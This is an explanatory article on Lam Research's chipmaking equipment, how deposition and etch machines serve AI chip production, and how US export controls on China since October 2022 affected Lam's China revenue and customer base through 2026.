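# Lam Research and US Export Controls on Chipmaking Equipment for China

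## What Lam Research makes and why AI chips depend on it

Lam Research is an American company that makes machines for fabs, the factories that produce chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Its main products add films of metal or insulator to a wafer (deposition) and cut patterns into them (etch). No fab, in China or elsewhere, can make the processors or memory for AI systems without both kinds of machine. The US government has restricted what Lam may sell and service in China since October 2022, yet China supplied 35% of Lam's revenue in the quarter that ended on 27 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). Lawmakers and the industry disagree about what the controls have cost Lam and how far its machines have helped Chinese chipmakers, and much of that argument depends on what the machines do and who else can make them.

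David Lam, an engineer, founded Lam Research in 1980, and the company is based in Fremont, California. For the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, Lam Research (2026) reported revenue of $23.2 billion, about a quarter more than the year before, and net income of $7.3 billion. Its most significant customers from 2023 to 2025 included Samsung and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), according to Lam Research's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to US regulators. Morningstar's *Lam Research Corp* adds Intel and Micron, and ranks Lam first in the world in etch and second in deposition.

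Lam Research earns revenue from new machines and from customer support, which covers spare parts, service, upgrades and Reliant, a line of older-generation machines. In the June 2026 quarter, new machines brought in $4.25 billion and support brought in $2.47 billion. In the following quarter, new machines brought in $5.73 billion of its $8.22 billion in revenue, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lam Research beat estimates but shares sold off after Q1 2027 filing* (2026). Support matters for export controls because fabs still need parts and engineers for machines they bought years ago, and a government can cut those off as well as new sales.

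### Building one layer of a chip

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, with transistors at the bottom and wiring above. Making one takes more than a hundred different pieces of equipment, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which investigated the equipment industry in 2025. The fab repeats the same few operations on each wafer, often for hundreds of steps.

A typical pass starts with deposition. In chemical vapour deposition, gases react at the wafer's surface and leave a solid film. Atomic layer deposition feeds in the gases one at a time, so that the reaction in each cycle stops by itself after adding a very thin layer. This is slow, but it coats the walls of a narrow hole as evenly as the flat surface around it. For copper wiring, the fab uses electroplating, which deposits metal on the wafer from a liquid bath.

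Lithography comes next. The fab coats the new film with a light-sensitive resist, projects a pattern onto it and washes part of the resist away, which leaves a stencil. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for lithography machines, which Lam does not make.

The wafer then goes into an etch chamber, where an electric field turns a gas into a plasma. The plasma contains ions, which carry a charge, and radicals, which are neutral but highly reactive. Radicals move in every direction and react with any film the stencil leaves bare. Ions accelerate straight down and transfer their energy to the bottom of the cut. Together they turn the solid film into a gas that pumps remove. Because the ions arrive from above, the cut deepens much faster than it widens. The choice of gas depends on the material. Chlorine and hydrogen bromide work well on silicon, while fabs generally use fluorocarbons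 for silicon oxide and silicon nitride, as *Beam experiments for reactive ion etching of silicon (Si)-based materials* (2026) explains. A good etch also has high selectivity, meaning it removes the target film quickly and the stencil and neighbouring films slowly. Afterwards the fab strips the resist, cleans the wafer (Lam sells machines for this too) and starts on the next layer.

Deposition and etch can also make up for some of a lithography machine's limits. In spacer patterning, the fab prints a line, coats it with a thin, even film, and etches the film off every flat surface so that it remains only on the line's two sides. The fab then removes the line, leaving two narrow ridges where the lithography machine could print one line. A second round doubles the number again. This requires extra passes through the deposition and etch machines, each with its own chance of error. Because a fab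 without the newest lithography can reach finer dimensions this way, machines like Lam's are even more important in China.

### Logic, high-bandwidth memory and 3D NAND

The processors that train and run AI models are logic chips made at the most advanced nodes. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and its name in nanometres is now only a rough label. In gate-all-around transistors, the newest design, current flows through several thin, stacked sheets of silicon, and the gate that switches the current wraps around each sheet. To build one, the fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches the stack into a narrow strip, and dissolves the silicon-germanium, leaving the silicon intact. It must then use atomic layer deposition to fill the gaps between the sheets, first with insulator and then with metal.

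At this scale, a few stray atoms matter. *Cryogenic‐Assisted Hydrogen Fluoride Surface Reactions Enabling Reversibly Ultra‐High Selectivity* notes that ion bombardment roughens surfaces, and that this roughness can make a device slower or less reliable. One remedy is atomic layer etching, which removes material in controlled cycles and is the reverse of atomic layer deposition. Deposition also has to be precise, especially in the contacts that join transistors to the wiring. These contacts are so narrow that a small void in the tungsten or molybdenum filling them can ruin the chip, and Lam Research sells a family of machines just for filling them.

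AI processors need data delivered quickly, so they sit beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips. Each DRAM cell stores its bit as charge in a tall, thin capacitor, which requires a deep etch. Stacking requires another deep etch, because signals have to pass vertically through the chips. To make these vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, the fab etches holes deep into the silicon, lines them with insulator, fills them with copper by electroplating, and grinds the back of the wafer until the copper shows. Lam makes machines for both the etching and the copper filling. Lam Research's *Everything You Need to Know About VECTOR® TEOS 3D* describes one of the company's newer deposition tools, which lays down the very thick insulating films that stacked chips need, on wafers that have bowed.

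Keeping the walls straight is the hard part of etching a deep hole in silicon. One common method alternates short bursts of etching with bursts of a gas that coats the walls. Another, which *Recent Advances in Reactive Ion Etching and Applications of High-Aspect-Ratio Microfabrication* describes, runs at about −100 °C. Fluorine radicals etch the silicon while a little oxygen forms a thin protective oxide. Ions hit the floor of the hole with full force and strip the oxide there, but they barely touch the walls.

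A shortage of HBM can limit how many AI processors a country makes. The House Select Committee on the CCP cited an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei could produce 800,000 of its best AI chips in 2025 by drawing on a stockpile of HBM, but only about 300,000 in 2026 if China could not make enough of the memory itself. Other estimates for 2025 were only 200,000 to 250,000, so these figures are uncertain.

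The third product, 3D NAND, is the flash memory in data centres' solid-state drives, where it stores training data and the models themselves. It depends on Lam's specialities more than the other two do. Manufacturers increase its capacity by stacking memory cells vertically. They deposit alternating layers of silicon oxide and silicon nitride, etch holes through the stack, and line each hole with films that store charge. Then they cut slits, dissolve the nitride through them, and fill the empty levels with metal. Each hole forms a memory cell at every metal level it crosses. TechSpot reported that by 2025 manufacturers had passed 200 layers and were planning for 400, and *Necking Reduction at Low Temperature in Aspect Ratio Etching of SiO2* predicts 500 to 1,000.

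The holes must be at least a hundred times as deep as they are wide. A drinking straw with those proportions would be more than half a metre long. Inside such a hole, gas particles hit the walls far more often than they hit one another, and according to *Beam experiments for reactive ion etching of silicon (Si)-based materials*, only roughly 1% of radicals reach the bottom. The etch therefore slows as the hole deepens and has to rely mostly on ions.

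The industry's main solution is cryogenic etching, which keeps the wafer very cold, typically below −80 °C according to *Atomic Force Microscopy (AFM)-Based Metrology for Advanced Etching in Three-Dimensional Integrated Circuits*. When the process etches silicon oxide, a fluorocarbon gas settles on the cold surface as a thin layer, and ions from the plasma then trigger the reaction. The cold also stabilises the protective film on the walls and slows wear on the stencil. Lill, Wang and colleagues at Lam, the University of Colorado and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory compared hydrogen fluoride gas with separate fluorine and hydrogen gases, both at low temperature. Hydrogen fluoride doubled the etch rate through the oxide and nitride stack, from 310 to 640 nanometres a minute according to TechSpot.

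Lam says its commercial version, Cryo 3.0, also more than doubles the etch rate, but it is comparing Cryo 3.0 with conventional processes, whereas the team's experiment compared two cold processes. Lam also said at the launch that chipmakers had already produced five million wafers with its cryogenic etch. If Lam's own figure is even roughly right, chipmakers were using the method in production long before then.

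### From toolmaker to data centre

Lam is several steps removed from AI users in the supply chain. Data centre operators buy servers built around processors from designers such as Nvidia or AMD. These designers own no fabs, so they pay a foundry such as TSMC, which makes chips for other companies, to produce the logic chips. Memory companies make the HBM and the NAND. Foundries and memory companies buy their machines from Lam and its competitors, so demand for AI reaches Lam with some delay. Lam credits AI for its record revenue, and EconoTimes' *Lam Projects Wafer-Fabrication Equipment Spending Above $200 Billion in 2027* (2026) reports that the company expects the world's fabs to spend more than $200 billion on equipment in 2027, unless clean-room space or parts run short.

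Five toolmakers receive most of this money: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The House Select Committee on the CCP estimates their share of the market at 80–85%. It compared their combined 2024 revenue of $97.5 billion with an industry total of $117.1 billion, which works out to 83%. The estimate is rough because the companies' fiscal years differ and their revenue appears to include service, whereas the industry total covers equipment.

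Within that group, Lam and ASML hold very different positions. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Canon and Nikon compete with it only in older kinds of lithography. When the Dutch government blocks EUV exports to China, Chinese fabs cannot buy the machines from anyone else. Lam, by contrast, competes with Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Hitachi in etch, and with Applied Materials, the Dutch firm ASM International and South Korea's Wonik IPS in deposition. Lam told investors in 2025 that US controls give an advantage to foreign competitors that do not face them. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the list of competitors supports the claim.

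Chinese toolmakers are another alternative, though still a small one. They held 14% of their home market in 2023, up from 6% in 2020, and made most of those gains outside lithography.

Replacing a supplier takes time because a fab has to test a machine at length before using it in production. According to Lam Research, a customer that has approved a machine for a given step generally keeps it for that step and that generation of chip. This protects Lam much more on existing production lines than on new ones, where the fab has not yet chosen its machines.

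### Machines for old and advanced chips alike

US export rules mainly target advanced chips, which roughly means logic at 16/14 nanometres or below, NAND with 128 layers or more, and the densest DRAM. This boundary works well for EUV lithography because the machines cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so nobody would buy one to make chips for washing machines.

Many etch and deposition machines can be used to make both older and advanced chips. Engineers choose the gases, pressure, power and temperature for each step, so a chamber that cuts trenches for an older chip can often handle the less demanding layers of a newer one. Even the most advanced processors have many such layers, including the broad wiring near the top. Lam Research also offers many of the advances in its newest products as upgrades to machines that customers already own, which further blurs the line between equipment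 for older and advanced chips.

The House Select Committee on the CCP calls such equipment "node-agnostic". When the committee reported in 2025, most Chinese companies could buy it without a licence, and the committee warned that a buyer could pass a machine on to another fab or use it for better chips than US officials had expected. It wanted the US to control all machines that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size that all modern fabs use. Such a broad rule would be hard to design around, but it would also stop sales to fabs that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, which the existing rules were meant to allow. Cryogenic etch machines are easier to single out because a rule can specify a temperature. The MATCH Act, a 2026 bill, would ban their sale to China.

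### The legal tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. Its basic instrument is the export licence, which a seller must obtain before shipping controlled goods and which BIS may refuse. A countrywide control requires a licence for a certain kind of machine, whoever the Chinese buyer is. In 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP counted more than three dozen kinds of tools under such controls, all of them useful only for advanced chips. The Entity List names organisations that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy, and US companies need a licence to send them any controlled goods, including node-agnostic machines. Americans also need a licence to service equipment in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. The foreign direct product rule extends US control to goods made abroad with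 US technology. Nearly every complex machine contains a chip made this way, so BIS could in principle use the rule against almost any toolmaker in the world, but it has exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. Both restrict some exports under their own laws, but neither has barred its companies from supplying and servicing the full range of tools that US companies must withhold from listed Chinese fabs.

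## The October 2022 rule and the fall and return of Lam's China sales

On 7 October 2022 BIS issued a rule intended to keep China from making advanced chips. BIS cited urgency and skipped the usual public comment, so the controls on machines and fabs took effect the same day. Lam's quarterly revenue from China then fell by almost half, from $1.53 billion in the September 2022 quarter to $0.83 billion in the June 2023 quarter. The next quarter it doubled to $1.69 billion, although the controls were still in force.

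### Controls on machines, fabs and people

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) lists deposition machines, used to make the metal parts of advanced chips, that need a licence for any buyer in China. One entry covers atomic layer deposition machines that can fill a hole with tungsten or cobalt without leaving a void, when the hole is under 40 nanometres wide and more than five times as deep as it is wide. Lam sells a product family for filling holes of this kind. The bureau left plasma etchers off the list and in an older category that requires a licence for countries such as Iran, Syria and North Korea but not for China, so whether Lam could sell an etcher in China depended on the buyer.

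The control on fabs therefore mattered more for much of what Lam sells. BIS required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction if the seller knew it would go to a Chinese fab that made advanced chips. Advanced chips included those that met the usual thresholds for logic and NAND, any logic chip with non-planar transistors, and DRAM with a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of 18 nanometres or less.

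"Any item" includes spare parts. US export rules normally contain exceptions, including one for replacement parts, but BIS allowed none here. A company selling chipmaking equipment also needed a licence if it did not know what kind of chips the fab made, so Lam had to investigate its customers. Goods that would help Chinese companies build their own chipmaking equipment needed a licence too.

BIS said it would presumptively deny license applications, except those for fabs owned by companies from the United States or certain friendly countries, which it would judge case by case. Most sellers therefore had little reason to apply. BIS expected the controls on fabs to bring only 25 more applications a year.

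The control on people took effect on 12 October. It required "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and US companies) to get a licence before shipping equipment to an advanced Chinese fab, arranging such a shipment or servicing a machine there, even if the equipment was outside US jurisdiction. Lam has factories in Malaysia, Taiwan, South Korea and Austria, and without this requirement a company in its position might have tried to supply Chinese fabs from abroad. For the listed types of machine, the requirement applied at every fab in China, whatever chips it made.

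Together, the controls on fabs and people stopped Lam from servicing machines it had already installed in advanced Chinese fabs. BIS controlled the spare parts and software needed to service machines under US jurisdiction, and it restricted engineers' work on machines outside that jurisdiction.

BIS based the ban on its power to restrict support for weapons of mass destruction. That power generally applies only to people who know their work contributes to a weapons programme. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made this hard to know, and it told US persons in advance that work for advanced fabs would require a licence.

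### Lam's response and its forecast

Lam stopped shipments and support to the affected customers within two weeks, as chief executive Tim Archer told investors on 19 October (Lam Research, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2022). The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* cited a Financial Times report that Applied Materials and KLA were also cutting services to Chinese clients.

Some customers may have been left with machines they could not use. During the parts shortage of 2022, Lam had shipped machines with missing components, planning to complete them later. An analyst asked whether any of these were now unfinished in restricted fabs. Archer would not say, but he confirmed that Lam could not ship anything to those customers.

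Multinationals with fabs in China had US authorisation to keep receiving machines and service, and Archer said Lam's business with them was effectively unchanged. Chinese-owned fabs that made only older chips could also keep buying. If a facility made both older and advanced chips, Archer understood that all of it would probably be restricted.

Lam estimated that the rule would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in revenue in calendar 2023, or about 12–15% of its fiscal 2022 revenue. The headline of TechNode's *Lam Research could lose 30% of revenue due to US chip restrictions* (2022) is wrong because 30% was China's entire share of Lam's revenue in the September 2022 quarter. Lam's estimate covered new machines, spare parts and service, and the company declined to break it down. The estimate also assumed that the lost business would have grown in 2023, by an amount Lam did not disclose.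 Nobody can confirm or refute the estimate from Lam's later revenue, because what Lam would have sold without the rule is unknown.

The lost customers were also unusually profitable. Lam expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 46% to about 44.5% in the next quarter. Chief financial officer Doug Bettinger attributed this mainly to the lost Chinese business. He expected no large write-off because Lam could rework machines intended for restricted customers.

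### YMTC

In December 2022 BIS added Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main maker of NAND, to the Entity List. The October rule had already cut off YMTC's advanced production, because the company made NAND with 128 layers or more. The listing went further because it applied to the whole company. Under the October rule alone, Lam could in principle have sold YMTC machines for a separate fab making older chips. After the listing, Lam would have needed a licence for those machines too.

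NAND makers supplied 39% of Lam's revenue from new machines in the September 2022 quarter, so losing a large NAND customer hurt Lam in one of its strongest markets. The share of the forecast loss that came from YMTC is unknown. Lam Research (2023) named YMTC in its annual report among the customers for which it needed or might need licences, and warned that BIS might not grant them, but gave no sales figure. Since Lam had already stopped restricted shipments in October, the listing probably added little to the immediate loss, but it did make the business harder to recover.

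### China revenue from fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2024

OpenCapital's *China — Revenue* (2026) gives Lam's China revenue by quarter. Lam's fiscal year ends in late June, so fiscal 2023 contains the last quarter before the rule and the first three after it.

| Fiscal year | Sept. quarter | Dec. quarter | March quarter | June quarter | Full year | Share of Lam's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.61bn | $1.08bn | $1.28bn | $1.45bn | $5.42bn | 31% |
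| 2023 | $1.53bn | $1.26bn | $0.84bn | $0.83bn | $4.46bn | 26% |
| 2024 | $1.69bn | $1.49bn | $1.61bn | $1.51bn | $6.30bn | 42% |

These figures are consistent with Lam's own. Lam Research's *Form 10-Q* (2022) shows total revenue of $5.07 billion for the September 2022 quarter, and 30% of that is $1.52 billion. The quarterly amounts for fiscal 2022 and 2023 also match the 31% and 26% shares that Lam reported for those years. The fiscal 2024 share is calculated from OpenCapital's amounts and the total revenue of $14.91 billion given by Counterpoint Research (2024).

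China's share of Lam Research's revenue is a poor measure of how much Lam sold there. In the September 2022 quarter, Lam's sales in China were $1.53 billion, or 30% of its $5.07 billion in revenue. In the December 2023 quarter, they were $1.49 billion, or 40% of $3.76 billion. China's share rose even though sales there fell slightly, because revenue from everywhere else fell from $3.54 billion to $2.27 billion.

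Lam's revenue from China was 16% higher in fiscal 2024 than in fiscal 2022, the last full year before the rule. China's share of revenue rose from 31% to 42% over those two years, and about two-thirds of that rise came from a 27% fall in revenue from other countries.

In fiscal 2023 and 2024, changes in sales outside China affected Lam's total revenue more than changes in its China sales did. In fiscal 2023, sales outside China rose by about 10%, enough to lift total revenue slightly to $17.4 billion, a record at the time. In fiscal 2024, total revenue fell by 14% even though China revenue rose by 41%.

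### How much of the fall came from the rule

The rule came as memory makers were cutting their spending. On the October 2022 call, Lam Research forecast that fabs worldwide would spend more than 20% less on equipment in 2023, with memory accounting for a large part of the decline. Bettinger told an analyst that the forecast would have been "a little bit higher" without the restrictions on China. The slump could also reduce Lam's China revenue, which includes sales to foreign companies' fabs in China, including large ones owned by South Korean memory makers.

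The timing suggests the slump played a part. Lam stopped restricted shipments in October, so the rule should have reduced revenue quickly. China revenue fell by $0.27 billion in the December 2022 quarter, but it fell by more, $0.42 billion, in the next quarter. The delay could also have occurred because BIS allowed goods already on their way on 7 October to go through until 7 November, or because Lam sometimes records revenue well after it ships a machine.

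Comparing China with Lam's other markets gives a rough estimate of the rule's effect. In the three quarters after September 2022, Lam's revenue outside China averaged 11% less than in the September quarter, while its China revenue averaged 36% less. If China revenue had also fallen by 11%, it would have been about $1.1 billion higher over those nine months. By this estimate, the rule caused about two-thirds of the $1.7 billion drop from the September quarter's pace, and the slump caused the rest.

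That estimate depends on the assumption that Chinese demand would otherwise have followed demand elsewhere, which is doubtful. Lam was working through a backlog of delayed orders at the time. If most of those orders came from outside China, they raised revenue there and made the estimated loss too high. But Chinese demand for machines to make older chips was strong by 2024. If it was already growing in early 2023, then without the rule, revenue from China might have held up better than revenue elsewhere, and the true loss would be larger than $1.1 billion.

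Lam does not publish sales figures for each customer, which would settle much of this. In November 2024 the House Select Committee asked Lam how much of its China revenue since fiscal 2022 had come from transactions that required an export licence. In a letter the following February, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) complained that Lam had missed the original deadline and an extended one. Even a full answer would have left out the sales Lam lost.

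In early 2023 Lam began a restructuring and laid off about 1,650 employees, roughly 9% of its workforce. The company attributed the weak demand behind the cuts mainly to the memory market and also to the US restrictions.

### Why sales in China recovered

The memory slump outside China explains much of the rise in China's share. It cannot directly explain why Lam sold more in China, but it may have helped indirectly. Parts shortages limited how many machines Lam could deliver in 2022, and it had to decide which orders to fill first. Once customers elsewhere cut back and parts became easier to get, Lam had more capacity for Chinese orders.

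Stockpiling is another possible cause. China revenue peaked for the period at $1.69 billion in the September 2023 quarter, just before BIS updated its rule in October. For Lam, the update mainly added certain etch machines to the list of those that need a licence for any Chinese buyer. A rush to buy before the update should have left a gap in sales afterwards, but China revenue stayed between $1.49 billion and $1.61 billion in each of the next three quarters. Chinese fabs may still have been buying early because they feared further rules, but we can't separate such purchases from ordinary expansion using revenue figures alone. Before the 2022 rule there seems to have been little hoarding, at least of spare parts. Archer said that customers, including Chinese ones, had built up only a modest stock because of the shortages.

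Chinese DRAM makers may have contributed too. They could buy Lam's machines without a licence for fabs whose chips stayed above the 18-nanometre threshold, as long as the machines were not on the BIS list. Counterpoint Research reported in 2024 that Lam's worldwide DRAM revenue had risen by 168% from a year earlier. It linked the rise to HBM and DDR5, the newest standard type of DRAM, and did not mention China, so the figure does not show how much Chinese companies bought.

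Spending by Chinese fabs on equipment for older chips, which the October 2022 rule left largely unrestricted, is the explanation with the most direct support. Counterpoint named strong Chinese spending of this kind as one of two main reasons for Lam's 21% revenue growth in the June 2024 quarter, alongside demand for memory. Lam reported that its customer support revenue, which includes the Reliant line of older-generation machines, grew by 14% in fiscal 2023, and credited demand for equipment for older chips. Chinese spending on this equipment is the most likely main cause of the recovery, but its exact contribution is unknown because the 14% figure is also worldwide and Counterpoint put no amount on the Chinese spending.

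## Blacklisted customers, 2024 to 2026

Lam's China revenue recovered in fiscal 2024 largely because of sales to companies that the US government restricted soon afterwards. On 2 December 2024 BIS added about 140 organisations to the Entity List, including SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, three Chinese chipmakers with links to Huawei. From then on, Lam needed a licence to send them even machines for older chips.

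At the same time, BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to equipment made in countries such as South Korea and Malaysia, including equipment made by subsidiaries of American companies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The 2022 rule already restricted what Lam could ship from its factories in both countries, and the change gave BIS jurisdiction over the machines themselves.

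BIS also restricted exports of HBM to China for the first time. That gave Chinese companies more reason to make HBM themselves, which requires machines like Lam's. But a fab that makes HBM now counts as advanced. BIS replaced the 2022 half-pitch test and now treats DRAM as advanced if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, it stores more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or it has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die.

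SwaySure and Pengxinxu belong to a subsidiary of the agency that manages Shenzhen's state assets. The same subsidiary owns Pengxinwei, a maker of advanced logic chips that BIS listed in December 2022, and SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking equipment. SiEn's connection is looser, but Huawei had at least held serious talks about investing in it. In October 2024 the leaders of the House committee wrote to the Commerce Department that SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn appeared to be part of a secret Huawei network.

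All three were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of each of the five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. One SiCarrier subsidiary appears to specialise in etching machines, so Lam was selling equipment to sister companies of a possible competitor.

### What the House committee counted

In October 2025 the committee published the results of an 11-month investigation. The investigation used sales data from the toolmakers covering fiscal 2022 to 2024 and part of fiscal 2025. The committee assumed the data were accurate and did not publish the underlying documents, so outsiders cannot check its totals.

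The committee called a company "restricted" if it was on the Entity List, a Treasury Department list that limits American investment, or a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies, or if it was a known affiliate of a company on one of those lists. Only the Entity List restricts exports, so Lam could sell to some "restricted" companies without a licence.

Where Lam did need a licence, BIS might have granted one. BIS listed SMIC, China's largest foundry, in 2020 but still licensed many sales to it. One toolmaker, which the committee did not name, applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. BIS approved 110 and denied 22; the rest were pending or returned without a decision. The committee said it had not looked for illegal conduct and did not allege any. Each toolmaker told the committee that its operations complied with export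 controls or that it had adequate compliance procedures.

The committee found that Lam's sales to companies already restricted when they bought fell from 29% of its China revenue in fiscal 2023 to 7% in fiscal 2024. Over the same period, sales to all companies restricted by February 2025, including sales made before the restrictions, rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The difference between the two measures is sales to companies that were restricted only after they bought. The amounts below apply the committee's percentages to Lam's China revenue of $4.46 billion in fiscal 2023 and $6.30 billion in fiscal 2024.

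| Lam's customers in China | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already restricted when they bought | $1.3bn (29%) | $0.4bn (7%) | −$0.9bn |
| Restricted later, by February 2025 | $0.4bn (10%) | $3.3bn (52%) | +$2.8bn |
| Not restricted by February 2025 | $2.7bn (61%) | $2.6bn (41%) | −$0.1bn |
| All customers in China | $4.5bn | $6.3bn | +$1.8bn |

The committee wrote that Lam had shifted $900 million of sales away from restricted customers and $2 billion towards newer ones. The second figure is too low because it is the rise in sales to all companies restricted by February 2025, net of the $900 million fall. Sales to the newer customers rose by about $2.8 billion, more than the entire growth in Lam's China revenue that year.

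This fits the view that spending on equipment for older chips drove the recovery, since these customers could still buy many of Lam's machines without a licence.

### Did Lam redirect its sales?

The committee suggested that Lam "may have shifted" sales from restricted companies to substitutes that did the same work. Its main evidence was that the share of Lam's China revenue from companies already restricted fell by 22 percentage points, while the share from all companies restricted by February 2025 rose by 20 points. Lam had a reason to look for customers that needed no licence. But the same figures could result from Chinese companies placing more orders, without Lam steering machines towards them.

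Some toolmakers gave the committee another explanation. They said that customers outside China had cut spending in 2023, and that to make up for the lost revenue, the toolmakers had shipped orders left over from 2021 and 2022 to customers in China. The committee did not say whether Lam was one of these toolmakers. If it was, some of the machines it shipped in fiscal 2024 went to buyers who had ordered them before the October 2022 rule, so Lam could not have taken those orders to replace customers it lost later.

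A surge in purchases by CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, could also explain much of the increase. CXMT was not on the Entity List when the committee reported, but it counted as restricted because the Defense Department had named it a Chinese military company in January 2025. Anything Lam sold to CXMT in fiscal 2024 would therefore appear in the $3.3 billion, although CXMT was on none of the three lists at the time. CXMT would not have been an obvious substitute for the customers Lam lost, because it makes DRAM, while SMIC mainly makes logic chips and YMTC makes NAND. Lam's worldwide DRAM revenue was rising quickly in 2024, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

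There is no direct evidence of how much CXMT bought from Lam. The committee wrote that CXMT was a customer of four of the five toolmakers but did not name the four. All five supplied Changxin Jidian, which has the same ultimate owner as CXMT but which the committee did not count as restricted. If CXMT's group bought mainly through Changxin Jidian, those purchases would not explain the rise.

Japan does not generally require Tokyo Electron to stop selling to companies on the US Entity List, so it had much less reason than Lam to look for replacement customers. Still, companies that were restricted only later rose from 22.6% to 30.0% of its China revenue between fiscal 2023 and 2024, which suggests that they were buying more equipment in general. But their share at Lam rose from 10% to 52%. General demand can explain that increase only if these companies particularly wanted the kinds of machine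 Lam makes, or if they had already bought from Tokyo Electron.

If SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn had accounted for most of the $3.3 billion, their listing in December 2024 should have cost Lam up to $0.8 billion a quarter, but Lam's revenue from China shows no visible drop. China supplied 34% of Lam's revenue in fiscal 2025, or about $6.3 billion, the same amount as the year before. Lam Research reported that China's share was 37% in the September 2024 quarter, before the listings, or about $1.5 billion. Revenue from China therefore averaged about $1.6 billion a quarter over the next three quarters.

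One explanation is that much of the $3.3 billion came from companies such as CXMT, which could still buy machines for older chips. Another is that new Chinese customers replaced the listed ones, repeating the pattern that worried the committee. On balance, the figures show that Lam relied heavily on customers the US was about to restrict, but not that it chose them to get around the controls. A breakdown of sales by customer would help settle the question, but the committee did not publish one.

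### Lam and the other toolmakers

From fiscal 2022 to March 2025, close to 4% of Lam's worldwide revenue came from companies that were already restricted when they bought. The figure was about 2% for Applied Materials and 1% for KLA. Applied's figure counts all sales to companies restricted by November 2024, including sales made before they were restricted, so it is not strictly comparable. Lam's share was unusually high in fiscal 2023, at 7.5%, and fell to about 3% the next year.

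The foreign toolmakers sold much more to such companies than the US ones did. In 2024, ASML sold them $2.98 billion of equipment and Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion, while the three US companies together sold $786 million. Lam sold about $440 million of that, more than half. Of the two foreign companies, only Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam.

Between 2022 and 2024, sales to restricted companies fell by 56% at the US toolmakers and more than tripled at the two foreign ones. The committee concluded that US controls had put American companies at a disadvantage. But the tripling overstates how much business the foreign companies gained. After the US listed YMTC in December 2022, for example, sales to YMTC counted as sales to a restricted company, even if YMTC bought no more than before.

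Companies that were already restricted in 2024 or were restricted later supplied 25% of Lam's worldwide revenue that year. The share was 19% for ASML and Tokyo Electron combined and 20% for Lam and KLA combined, so KLA's own share was below 20%. Lam sold relatively little to companies already on US lists, but it depended more than most of its competitors on companies that would soon be added.

### The affiliates rule

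Until September 2025, a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List could often buy equipment that its parent could not, because BIS had to list such subsidiaries one by one. The affiliates rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, extended a listed company's restrictions to any company in which it owned 50% or more. The restrictions also applied to companies that the subsidiary owned in turn.

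The rule would not have extended the restrictions on Pengxinwei, which BIS listed in 2022, to SwaySure and Pengxinxu. The three companies shared an owner at the time, but Pengxinwei did not own the other two. The committee wanted BIS to apply a threshold below 50% to affiliates of listed Chinese fabs, and noted that Chinese companies can cooperate without any formal ownership links.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, after about six weeks, as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end a year later, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) linked the extension to the truce. The rule was still suspended in early December 2026 and will return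 in January unless BIS acts again.

Lam estimated that limits on shipments to certain Chinese customers would cut its China sales by $600 million in 2026, according to Zacks' *Will LRCX's China Revenue Drop Below 30% Hurt 2026 Growth Outlook?*. That is about 3% of Lam's $20.6 billion revenue in calendar 2025. Belcourt's *LRCX -- FQ2 FY2026 Earnings Review*, an unsigned summary of Lam's January 2026 call, attributed the $600 million to the affiliates rule. But by then BIS had suspended the rule until November. If the estimate depended on the rule, Lam probably avoided most of the loss.

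### The order on Hua Hong

In April 2026 the Commerce Department told several equipment companies to stop some shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported the order on 28 April, citing two people familiar with it. Her sources believed the companies included Lam, Applied Materials and KLA. Lam did not immediately respond to her request for comment.

The department used "is-informed" letters, which tell particular companies that certain shipments need a licence. The letters are much quicker to issue than a rule, but they bind only the companies that receive them. The department had sent similar letters to Lam, Applied and KLA in 2022 before turning the restrictions into a general rule. Under the Trump administration, such letters have not always led to regulations.

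The order covered two sites, Fab 6 in Shanghai and another called 8a, which was believed to be under construction. Fab 6 shows why controls based on the type of chip are hard to apply. Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali described it as a fab for 28/22-nanometre chips, well outside the US definition of advanced logic. But Reuters had earlier reported that Huali began developing 7-nanometre chips there in 2025 with SiCarrier's support, and planned to have capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. SMIC was the only Chinese company already making 7-nanometre chips, and Huawei planned to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong.

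Whether the 2022 rule applied depended on what a seller knew about a fab, and the letters removed any doubt about Fab 6. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed the order but argued it would work only if it also covered shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. Hua Hong might also replace the American machines with foreign or Chinese ones.

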